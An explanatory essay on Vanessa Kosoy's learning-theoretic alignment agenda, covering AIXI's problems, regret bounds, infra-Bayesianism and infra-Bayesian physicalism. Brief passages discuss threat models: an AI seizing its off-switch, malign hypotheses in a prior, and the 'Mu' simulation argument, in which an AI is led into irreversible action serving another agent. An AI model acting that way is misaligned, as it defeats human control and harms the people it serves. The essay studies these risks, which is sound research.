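# Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda for AI alignment and its relation to MIRI

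## What the agenda aims to do and the arguments for it

Vanessa Kosoy is a mathematician who wrote algorithms in the software industry for many years, mostly for computer vision, before turning to the dangers of advanced AI in the 2010s. Kosoy now leads research at a small group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and has long received funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to treat AI as a threat to human survival.

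Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, an AI's designer could state assumptions about the world and the user, then prove that the design is aligned if those assumptions hold. The name comes from learning theory, the mathematics of how much data and computation a learner needs.

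In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. This definition extends beyond existing AI to humans and any aliens there may be. She concentrates on agents because the catastrophes she worries about come from AIs that plan this way, and because an AI able to protect people from them would have to plan this way too.

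### Environments, policies and regret

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) sets out the formal version. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. An environment is a function that takes the history so far and the latest action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. A policy takes the history and returns a probability distribution over the next action. Together, a policy π and an environment μ determine the probability of every history, so one can compute the expected total reward, V(π, μ). A discount factor γ just below 1 makes later rewards count for slightly less, and a scaling factor keeps the total between 0 and 1.

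The agent does not know which environment it faces. It starts with a hypothesis class, which is the set of environments it considers possible, and a prior, which gives each of them a probability. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one that earns the most on average over the prior. Regret measures what ignorance costs in one particular environment:

Regret(π, μ) = max over π′ of V(π′, μ) − V(π, μ)

Here the maximum is the value a policy tailored to μ would achieve, and V(π, μ) is the value the agent actually achieves. A regret bound is a theorem that caps this gap for every environment in the class. An agent learns the class if its regret in each environment shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, meaning that the distant future counts almost as much as the present. This assumes that the true environment is in the class. When it isn't, the setting is nonrealizable, and most of the classical guarantees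 for reinforcement learning no longer hold.

### AIXI and what it leaves out

Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment. Its prior formalises Occam's razor by giving simpler environments more weight, roughly 2^−ℓ for an environment whose shortest program is ℓ bits long. AIXI then follows the Bayes-optimal policy. It is "perfect" only in the sense of being as powerful as possible, and Kosoy told Petillo that it would not be safe at all, because someone would still have to give it the right goal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) identifies five problems with AIXI, which make up most of the theoretical problems the programme aims to solve.

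The obvious problem is computation. No algorithm can run AIXI, because some programs in its hypothesis class never halt and no general procedure can pick them out. Capping the resources of each hypothesis makes the agent computable but typically still far too slow. Efficient algorithms exist for small Markov decision processes, environments with a modest number of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. But they assume that every mistake is reversible, and a small table of states describes the real world poorly. Kosoy hopes for a "frugal universal prior" but does not yet have one. It would be rich enough to capture a great variety of phenomena and structured enough for an efficient algorithm to learn.

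AIXI's goals also depend only on its own observations, whereas people care about things they will never see, such as how many strangers have malaria. One possible fix is to score each stream of observations by the expected value of the real quantity given that stream. Kosoy objects that this expectation averages over many possible universes, while a guarantee should hold in the actual one. Worse, two agents with different senses receive different streams, so there would be no shared basis for calling their goals aligned.

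Another problem is where AIXI measures simplicity. Physicists call a theory simple when the equations for its particles or fields are short. AIXI instead looks for short programs that output its own observations, and the laws of physics become far more complicated when rewritten as laws about colour values on a retina. Such an agent gives itself a privileged place in its own hypotheses, a problem Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege.

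Finally, AIXI defines an ideal agent but gives no way to recognise a real one. An AI that has to learn its user's values needs some account of what it means for a human, who is far from ideal, to have goals. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring any policy's intelligence by its expected reward under AIXI's prior, but the score depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of programming language and takes the reward as given. Inferring the goal from behaviour is difficult because, for any policy, some utility function rewards following exactly that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argued on such grounds that behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal. Kosoy thinks it can, and her proposed alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, depends on this.

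### Guarantees for one world at a time

The remaining problem is that AIXI does best on average over its prior, but we live in one particular universe. Kosoy wants a guarantee for each environment in the class, as learning theorists usually do. She wants this partly because, if an AI is supposed to learn human values, someone has to show that it can do so from the available data in a reasonable time, and a regret bound is the kind of theorem that would show this. She also points out that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they turned out to be able to design rockets.

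Two environments are enough to rule out such a guarantee for AIXI. In the first, going left on the first move leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every step forever, and going right leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. The second is the mirror image, with heaven on the right and hell on the left. If a policy goes left with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1, so any policy has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of the two, however long it runs. The agent finds out which environment it is in only after the first move, when it can no longer change the outcome. A Bayes-optimal policy still exists, but it makes that move from its prior alone, before it has learned anything. If the prior puts 60% on the mirror image, for example, the policy goes right and has a 40% chance of ending up in hell.

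Hell here is a trap, an irreversible transition after which the agent can never recover the lost reward. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* includes a proof that the problem lies in the hypothesis class and not in Bayesian reasoning. If any policies can learn a countable class, then the Bayes-optimal ones learn it too, provided that the prior gives every member some probability. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes there are no traps, which is a questionable assumption when studying catastrophes.

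Ruling out traps isn't enough either. Suppose a terminal has a 20-bit password, which the agent types one bit at a time. After the twentieth bit, the right password opens a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there, and a wrong one returns the agent to an empty prompt with no reward. Every mistake is reversible. The environment is also simple to describe, with a few fixed rules plus the 20 bits of the password, and an agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in a few dozen steps at most. Ideally, regret would scale with these small numbers. But there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible passwords and a near miss has the same result as any other wrong password, so the agent needs about 524,000 tries on average, or more than ten million keystrokes. Each extra bit of password adds one bit to the description and doubles the average number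 of tries.

That rules out any regret bound that is polynomial in the description length and the travel time and also grows more slowly than the time horizon. Since no agent could do better with traps and passwords, Kosoy thinks they show that theorists have to define the guarantees differently, not that the agent is flawed. With nonrealizability, by contrast, the agent's own design may be at fault.

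### Agents that model each other

A learner with limited computing power can, in practice, use only hypotheses that it has the computing power to run, and simulating the real world, which contains the learner, takes more than it has. This does more harm in some cases than in others. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an observer who assumes that a coin has some fixed unknown bias and who therefore estimates the chance of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. If the coin in fact strictly alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable approximation. If the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the estimate never settles. It is 2/3 after each run of heads, just as a longer run of tails begins.

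With two agents, the mismatch is nearly unavoidable. A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true environment some positive probability. Bob is part of Alice's environment, so her prior has a grain of truth only if one of her hypotheses reproduces Bob exactly. But Bob is also modelling Alice, so an exact copy of him would have to simulate Alice simulating Bob, and so on without end. Giving Alice a larger hypothesis class only makes her harder for Bob to model. AIXI has the same problem. It considers all computable environments, but an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable.

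Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a solution using "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Kosoy objects that many different reflective oracles exist and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as though a central planner had designed the agents to be compatible.

One reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that a learner has to be able to simulate the truth to learn it. The reader's example was a hidden function that takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest clique (a set of points that all connect to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no connections among them). Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner who may choose the graph can submit one in which every point connects to every other.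 If the answer equals the number of points, the function measures cliques, and if the answer is 1, it measures independent sets. The reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It added that it seems extremely implausible that a hypothesis class could contain an exact description of the universe and still be one that people could write down in practice and an algorithm could feasibly learn. This is hard to dispute, though it is a judgment of plausibility, not a theorem. Infra-Bayesianism, the best-known part of Kosoy's work, is an attempt to prove guarantees for agents whose priors lack the grain of truth, meaning that they give no weight to an exact description of the universe.

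### The case for doing theory at all

Kosoy takes cryptography as her model for how mathematics could make an AI safe. Cryptographers prove that a protocol resists every possible attack so long as some stated assumption holds, for instance that a certain function is hard to invert. They usually cannot prove the assumption, but they know exactly what remains uncertain. A proof of alignment would likewise guarantee that an AI is aligned only if the proof's stated assumptions hold. Even a provably secure protocol fails if a user picks a birthday as a password, and Kosoy expects that checking the assumptions behind an alignment proof would take physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology as well as computer science. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she discussed what a project might do with a superintelligent AI and wrote that the one thing she would absolutely have to know in advance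 is that the AI is aligned. To establish that, she would rely on a lot of "detailed mathematical theory", with experiments and other sciences to validate the modelling assumptions.

She does not think experiments are enough on their own. A trend measured in today's systems may break at a phase transition, or developers may switch to an algorithm that behaves differently, and without a theory nobody will foresee the change. In the interview with Petillo she compared this to looking one step ahead when the cliff is three steps away. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study ones that nobody has built yet. Their results might be applied to real systems by combining them with a future theory of deep learning, or might lead to new kinds of algorithm that come with proofs. Failing that, engineers could work by analogy. Deep Q-learning, a method that uses neural networks, is already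 an analogue of a simpler algorithm that theorists understand.

Kosoy's boldest argument is that every fundamental question about agency matters for alignment. If nobody understands some aspect of agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and an AI that has it for reasons nobody can explain is probably unaligned. This is because only a narrow range of designs is aligned, and an unexplained factor is likely to put the AI outside that range.

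This would justify a great deal of research, perhaps too much. Someone who expects treaties or narrower AI systems to provide protection need not mind if an AI lacks some aspect of agency. Engineers also control some things whose workings they can't fully explain. Kosoy answers that they do this by trial and error, which she accuses AI companies of relying on and which fails when a single error is catastrophic.

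### Would a real AI resemble the ideal?

David Matolcsi, who has a background in pure mathematics and spent a three-and-a-half-month fellowship studying Kosoy's research, grants that idealised models can be useful. For example, nobody can predict Garry Kasparov's moves from his neurons, but one can prove that perfect play avoids the four-move checkmate that catches beginners, and then expect Kasparov to avoid it too. But Matolcsi doubts that AI will be that close to its ideal by the time it is dangerous. The first AIs able to defeat humanity might have roughly the abilities of Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined, plus the ability to copy themselves. Napoleon was a Bayesian agent in a weak sense, since he had goals and sometimes changed his mind on new evidence. Matolcsi argues that a sharper theory of Bayesian agents would still not have helped the British generals predict him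 or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful.

Kosoy gave a partial reply in an exchange with the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. She claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has regret that vanishes in the limit, averaged over some natural prior. This is a claim about performance, and she makes no strong claim about what goes on inside a capable AI. She thinks it holds for deep learning as well, although nobody can yet describe the prior or the speed of convergence. If she is right, the theory can apply to a messy system. But a statement about the limit is compatible with almost any behaviour before the limit is reached, including Napoleon's, so Matolcsi's objection holds for deep learning until someone derives the speed of convergence. The objection has less force against building a new kind of AI whose guarantees come with the design. Matolcsi's worry there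 is that opaque training methods will produce transformative AI first.

Byrnes disagrees with Kosoy about where to start. Byrnes prefers to begin with algorithms that might plausibly reach human-level ability and ask what would go wrong with each. Kosoy begins with a property that would make any AI safe, then looks for algorithms that provably have it. Byrnes finds this approach suspiciously easy in places. For example, it implies that the AI won't seize control of its off-switch, because doing so would score badly on the objective and the regret bound excludes bad scores. Byrnes suspects that this hides the hard part, and expects that nobody will manage to prove the bound for an AI capable of inventing new concepts without confronting such failures one by one.

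Kosoy returned to the comparison with cryptography, where a security proof doesn't need a list of attacks and the hard part is reaching the proof. She added that her framework still includes the problem of an AI whose learned parts pursue their own goals, which would appear there as malign hypotheses in the prior. The two positions seem closer than they sound, because a valid proof must account for any real failure that lowers the score, whatever the proof calls it. They differ on whether general theorems will lead researchers to the fix or whether someone has to find the fix before any theorem is possible.

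### Whether the theory will arrive in time

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy was "fairly optimistic" that the programme would lead to a solution, but much less sure that the solution would come in time. She thought progress per hour of work had been good, but most of the work remained. She told Petillo that AI capable of posing an existential risk was probably multiple decades away. In a 2025 discussion of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, she still thought it more likely than not that over fifteen years remained, and that two years would be too short for any method to reduce the risk much.

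None of this has led Kosoy to move towards other work. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) called the agenda "our last best chance" of solving the technical problem and argued that governance can only provide more time, which somebody then has to use. She repeated this in January 2026. The mentorship programme fell through for lack of money. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her unsuccessful bid to hire a third researcher for CORAL, lists the existing team as Kosoy and Alex Appel.

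In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimated chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. If that happens, such a team will have fifteen years to work on the mathematics only if governments or companies slow AI development.

Automation might also supply the research labor the agenda lacks. One reviewer of Kosoy's 2023 overview remarked that few people are thinking about what large numbers of automated alignment researchers should work on, and suggested that these researchers could solve the problems she has set out. AI is already doing mathematics of the relevant kind. Kearns and Roth, who work in machine learning theory, report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026) that AI tools now write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. In *Mathematicians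 are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a mathematician describes amateurs getting career-making theorems by asking AI for them.

But proving a stated theorem is only part of the job. A commenter in the same discussion thought many problems about the nature of agents were too hard or too ill-defined, so someone must first find a formal version that is tractable and still relevant to AI. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a researcher in the wider field of agent foundations found AI good at retrieving known facts and at some routine proofs, but "almost always useless" for anything novel. The researcher had used older models and was still testing the newer ones. Kosoy's agenda is better placed than most, since she says it has many problems that people could already work on in parallel. But while a computer can check a proof about regret, it is much less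 clear how anyone would check that a new definition of "the user's values" is the right one.

The help may not all go to safety work, either. In an older post, Kosoy imagined AI that reaches nearly human level by imitating people but still lacks some ingredients of general intelligence. Automation spreads, but AI improves little for a while. Then somebody finds the missing ingredients, "maybe with the help of AI researchers", and superhuman AI follows.

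## Infra-Bayesianism: definitions, theorems and a first experiment

An agent that can't describe the whole world may still be able to describe part of it. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the bits, and its probabilities for the odd ones may be badly wrong. Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis that covers only the even bits. Kosoy developed the framework with Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, and they began publishing it in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

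### Credal sets and the maximin rule

The hypothesis about the even bits is a credal set, which is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members.) This one contains every distribution that makes the even bits 0 with certainty, whatever probabilities it assigns to the odd bits. With only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as a 30–45% chance of rain. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when nothing justifies picking one probability from the range, and they used sets of distributions to represent it long before Kosoy did.

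A policy can have a different expected reward under each distribution in a credal set, so the agent needs a rule for comparing policies. Infra-Bayesianism uses the maximin rule, under which the agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest.

An agent that applied this rule to everything it considered possible would let far-fetched dangers run its life. Appel and Kosoy avoid this by putting an ordinary prior over many credal sets. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and credal set Cᵢ, the value of a policy π is

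V(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (min over μ in Cᵢ of the expected reward of π under μ)

The agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and averages across hypotheses as a Bayesian would. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.9 guarantees a reward of 0.8 for going out and 0.5 for staying at home, while another with weight 0.1 guarantees 0 for going out and 0.1 for staying at home. Going out scores 0.72 and staying at home 0.46, so the agent goes out. If it took the worst case over both hypotheses together, it would stay at home, because that guarantees 0.1 while going out guarantees 0.

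Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP that if the real world is in one of the sets, the agent will learn this and exploit it. The agent never has to compute which member of the set is the real world. This is how the framework avoids the problem of the missing grain of truth.

### Why the agent can't update each distribution separately

Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in a credal set, the obvious way to update it, can make an agent abandon a good plan. In an urn much like one Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, 1/3 of the balls are red and the other 2/3 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent bets on red or blue, and someone draws a ball. A correct bet pays 1, and yellow pays 1 whichever colour the agent chose. The share of yellow balls, y, could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red has an expected payoff of 1/3 + y, which may be as low as 1/3. A bet on blue has an expected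 payoff of (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3 whatever y is, so an agent following the maximin rule bets on blue.

Now someone looks at the ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the agent change its bet. By Bayes' rule, the probability of red is now (1/3)/(1 − y), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of blue is (2/3 − y)/(1 − y), which ranges from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case probability is higher for red, so the agent switches to red. Yet before the draw, the agent would have valued the plan "switch to red if the ball isn't yellow" at only 1/3, and staying with blue at 2/3.

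The worst case for blue is an urn with no blue balls. But two thirds of the balls in that urn are yellow, so the agent would probably have been paid anyway. Separate updating discards this fact, while an infradistribution keeps it. Each member of an infradistribution is a measure, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, together with a constant. To update on "not yellow", the agent removes yellow from each distribution without scaling up the rest, then adds whatever it would have earned from yellow to the constant. For each y, this leaves 1/3 on red, 2/3 − y on blue and a constant of y. Red scores 1/3 + y, which is 1/3 at worst, and blue scores 2/3 − y + y = 2/3. These scores are the same as before the draw, so the agent stays with blue. The update usually ends by rescaling the set so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1, but here both are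 already true.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993. Kosoy claims novelty mainly for connecting imprecise probability with reinforcement learning. The rule is odd in that the agent's new beliefs depend on its goals and on what it would have done if it had observed something different, whereas under Bayes' rule they depend on neither.

### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

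An agent can't fully model a predictor that can simulate it, so decision problems with predictors are a special case of nonrealizability. In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees $1,000 in an open box and can take either a closed box or both boxes. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, but agents that take only the closed box leave with $1,000,000.

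Hypotheses in reinforcement learning relate actions to observations and cannot directly express that a forecast matches the agent's choice. Appel and Kosoy treat the forecast as subject to Knightian uncertainty and add a rule that a false forecast sends the agent to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward.

| Agent's choice | Forecast: closed box only | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
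| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the forecast will be correct and takes only the closed box.

This looks like assuming the answer, because stipulating that false forecasts don't count already makes the agent take one box. Evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's choice as evidence about the forecast, leads to the same choice without infinite rewards.

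On AXRP, Kosoy replied by asking what model an agent would learn if it played the game repeatedly. The agent never sees a false forecast, so the Nirvana hypothesis fits everything it observes. If the prior includes that hypothesis, the agent converges to the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Kosoy added that the infinite reward need not be stipulated separately. A hypothesis can mark a false forecast as impossible by assigning it an empty set of distributions, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

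The framework also does better than evidential decision theory in counterfactual mugging. A predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. An evidential agent that has already seen heads refuses to pay, because paying can now only lose it money. An infra-Bayesian agent pays because its constants still include what the policy earns on tails, in the same way that they kept the bet on blue.

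The reply explains how a learner could come to act on the Nirvana hypothesis, but somebody still has to put that hypothesis in the prior. The trick also fails in one version of the problem, where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Even if the agent would do so, the predictor can forecast the opposite and keep the second box empty. The agent then never sees the second box full, so nothing exposes the false forecast. The worst case is $1,000, the same as for an agent that always takes both boxes, so the maximin rule does not favor the policy that could earn a million.

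Kosoy thinks the basic framework fails when the environment punishes an agent for what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. If the box sometimes fills at random, a false forecast might be exposed, and the agent gets the right answer again. The agent can achieve much the same by adding a little noise to its own actions, though it does slightly worse as a result. Kosoy called this "a little hacky" and wasn't sure that it had a deeper justification.

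### Regret bounds

The theorems concern simpler situations. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and nothing carries over between rounds except what it has learned. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives each arm a credal set over outcomes, which depends on an unknown true hypothesis. In each round, an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set and may base the choice on the whole history. Later papers call this a robust bandit.

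For example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day, and the residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, so the agent can learn it, but the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights, and the hypotheses don't specify it. Standard methods don't fit this problem because some need each arm's outcomes to follow a fixed distribution, and others need either few arms or a reward that varies regularly from arm to arm.

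Let V* be the highest worst-case expected reward that any arm offers under the true hypothesis. Regret after N rounds is N·V* minus the agent's expected total reward. N·V* is an easier benchmark than the reward of the best fixed choice in hindsight, which bandit theorists often use in adversarial problems. A good reason to use the easier benchmark is that, in the corresponding reinforcement learning problem, regret against the best choice in hindsight can be exponential in episode length.

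Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the data haven't ruled out. It picks the one with the highest V*, plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes rule out a substantial part of the set, and then repeats the process. The agent is thus optimistic in choosing a hypothesis but assumes the worst outcomes that hypothesis allows. Either it earns about V* per round, or it learns enough to shrink the set. Kosoy proved that regret over N rounds grows no faster than about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret per round to roughly a tenth. The bound also grows with the square of the dimension of the hypothesis class, and it becomes useless when a hypothesis's constraints barely intersect the set of possible outcomes. The hypotheses have to be linear constraints on the average outcome, and one of them has to be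 true. This is still a form of realizability, but a much weaker one, because the true hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, replaced the square of the dimension in the regret bound with the dimension itself and extended the theory to a form of reinforcement learning. They treat each episode as one round, in which the agent chooses a policy and then observes everything that happens. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, regret after T episodes is at most about √(H²S³AT). The best earlier bound, under slightly different assumptions, grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, the factor that depends on T falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

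Appel and Kosoy's prediction method imitates a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts keep violating it. The odds are set so that total wealth stays constant, and no bettor can win more than that total, which limits the violations. An extra bettor profits when the market's forecasts overestimate reward. Appel and Kosoy also give a general test for whether an agent can learn a class of hypotheses, based on how much reward it may have to give up while it can't yet tell them apart. They did not try to make the algorithm efficient.

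Kosoy has applied the same idea to pure prediction, with no actions or rewards. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2026), a learner predicts a set of labels, for example the characters that could come next in a file whose syntax it doesn't know. It makes a mistake if it omits the character that comes next or includes one that the syntax forbids. Kosoy proved that for any hypothesis class, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, about √N or about N, up to logarithmic factors. In the classical theory, where each hypothesis allows only one label, the √N case does not arise.

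### What a computer can do in reasonable time

A regret bound is of little use if the algorithm takes too long to choose an arm. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a case in which a learner runs in polynomial time and still has regret of about √T over T rounds. The arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The learner maintains an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and outcome it has come to expect. It plays one arm until the average outcome falls too far outside the ellipsoid, then stretches the ellipsoid to include the new information and picks another arm. It has to do this only about log T times. No learner could improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case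 of this problem.

Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of T^(2/3), for a learner that played each arm for a fixed number of rounds. After they gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, it improved the bound to √T. This is real research help, though people had already defined the problem.

Slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. This happens if the arms fill a general polytope, if the equations gain one more kind of multiplication, or if the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball. The simplex result seems the most damaging, because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex, and an agent that observes one of finitely many things is about the most natural case. In all of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak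 also constructed a problem in which that step is easy but learning is still hard. An efficient infra-Bayesian agent will therefore need hypotheses with some special structure, and the linear case on balls is so far a small example of such structure.

### A first implementation

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent stores only the corner points of each infradistribution, which is enough because the update rule never creates new ones. They first gave it a single measure and ran it on four ordinary two-armed bandits, where its choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's, as they should.

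They then told the agent only that one arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities may change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison each had a prior concentrated on a single corner of the allowed range, and some of those priors favour the first arm. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

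The agent also solved a version of Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, $1 in the open box and a possible $10 in the closed box. It took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the optimal policy. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start and had nothing to learn, so the experiment doesn't test Kosoy's claim about what a learning agent would come to believe.

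The most informative experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a dangerous world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. This isn't a trap, because the agent keeps playing afterwards. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is dangerous, while the Bayesian agents have a prior. Greedy agents take the action with the highest expected reward, and Thompson-sampling agents draw a hypothesis at random from their beliefs and act on it.

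| Share of dangerous worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so a median regret of 39.6 means that it pulled that arm 99 times. The paper's title is fair for worst-case robustness, but the paper compared the agent only with Bayesian agents, not with other methods that plan for the worst case.

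Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly. This doesn't contradict the √N theorems. The experiment with the dangerous arm compares the agent with one that knows the true world, a harder standard than V*, and Aryal and colleagues did not implement any of the theorems' algorithms. Their agent handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and a small number of hypotheses.

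### Are there still too few results?

In 2023 David Matolcsi complained that infra-Bayesianism had produced few results, which was reasonable at the time. The 2020 posts contained many definitions and basic theorems, but Kosoy had said on AXRP that the concrete regret bounds so far were for "some toy settings". She expected a first paper on bandits or on environments with states. The bandit paper came out in July 2025.

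The complaint is now out of date for bandits, where there are regret bounds, a matching lower bound, an efficient algorithm for one case and proofs that nearby cases are hard. It still applies to full reinforcement learning, which an agent acting in the world would need. Appel and Kosoy's bound for environments with states grows with the number of states, which would be astronomically large for the real world. Kosoy would prefer bounds that depend on the dimension of the hypothesis class, but nobody has proved them for this setting. It is also unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret there, even when the states and actions fit in a small table. The bound also assumes that the environment resets after every episode, so no mistake can do lasting harm. No comparable theorem exists for an agent that gets only one continuous run in a world with traps.

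## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the alignment protocol built on it

All of these theorems assume a boundary between the agent and its environment that only actions and observations cross. The real world has no such boundary, since an AI is a physical object like any other. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to build a theory of agents without that boundary. Kosoy's proposed method for aligning an AI, Physicalist Superimitation, depends on this theory, which so far has definitions and basic theorems but no regret bounds.

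### Why AIXI might conclude that it is in a simulation

AIXI's hypotheses have to predict AIXI's observations, so each one needs "bridge rules" in addition to the laws of physics. These rules specify where the agent is in the universe and how to turn the state of the physical world into pixel values. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel expect the bridge rules to take more bits to write down than the laws of physics.

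AIXI may take a long time to learn even a few thousand extra bits. A false hypothesis that is 500 bits shorter than the true one starts out 2^500 times as probable, and if it also predicts fairly well, the evidence against it may come in slowly. Some very odd hypotheses are also short. "Every pixel is black" is a simple statement about observations, so AIXI needs few extra bits to add "and then the laws of physics change." Kosoy and Appel give the example of throwing a towel on the camera, which should not lead an agent to expect different physics.

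The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out how someone could exploit such a prior. In Kosoy and Appel's version of the argument, people deploy a superintelligent AI called Kappa, and a superintelligent agent called Mu lives in some hypothetical other universe. Mu wants to influence our universe, so it runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings and arranges them so that very short bridge rules pick them out. Being in Mu's simulation is then a much simpler explanation of Kappa's observations than the truth, so Kappa becomes almost certain that it is being simulated. Mu chooses a moment to make the simulation depart from what would happen in our world, in a way that gives Kappa a reason to do something irreversible that benefits Mu. This works even if Mu doesn't exist, as long as Kappa considers Mu's universe possible and works out what Mu would want.

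Christiano regarded this as speculation and did not expect anyone to build an AI like Kappa. David Matolcsi also finds the scenario unrealistic in this form. But he thinks a capable AI might take some simulation argument seriously, and that it would be good to know which kinds of AI would. Kosoy thought the argument exposed a flaw in the theory, so she added Cartesian privilege to her list of problems with AIXI.

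### Finding the computations that the universe runs

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism describes the physical universe and the outputs of programs, but not the agent's observations. It consists of a set of possible physical states and a joint belief about which state is actual and what each program outputs. This belief is a variant of a credal set, so it can leave some probabilities unspecified. The agent appears in the hypothesis only as a program, its source code run on the histories it might remember. To locate itself in the universe, the agent has to work out which programs the universe is running.

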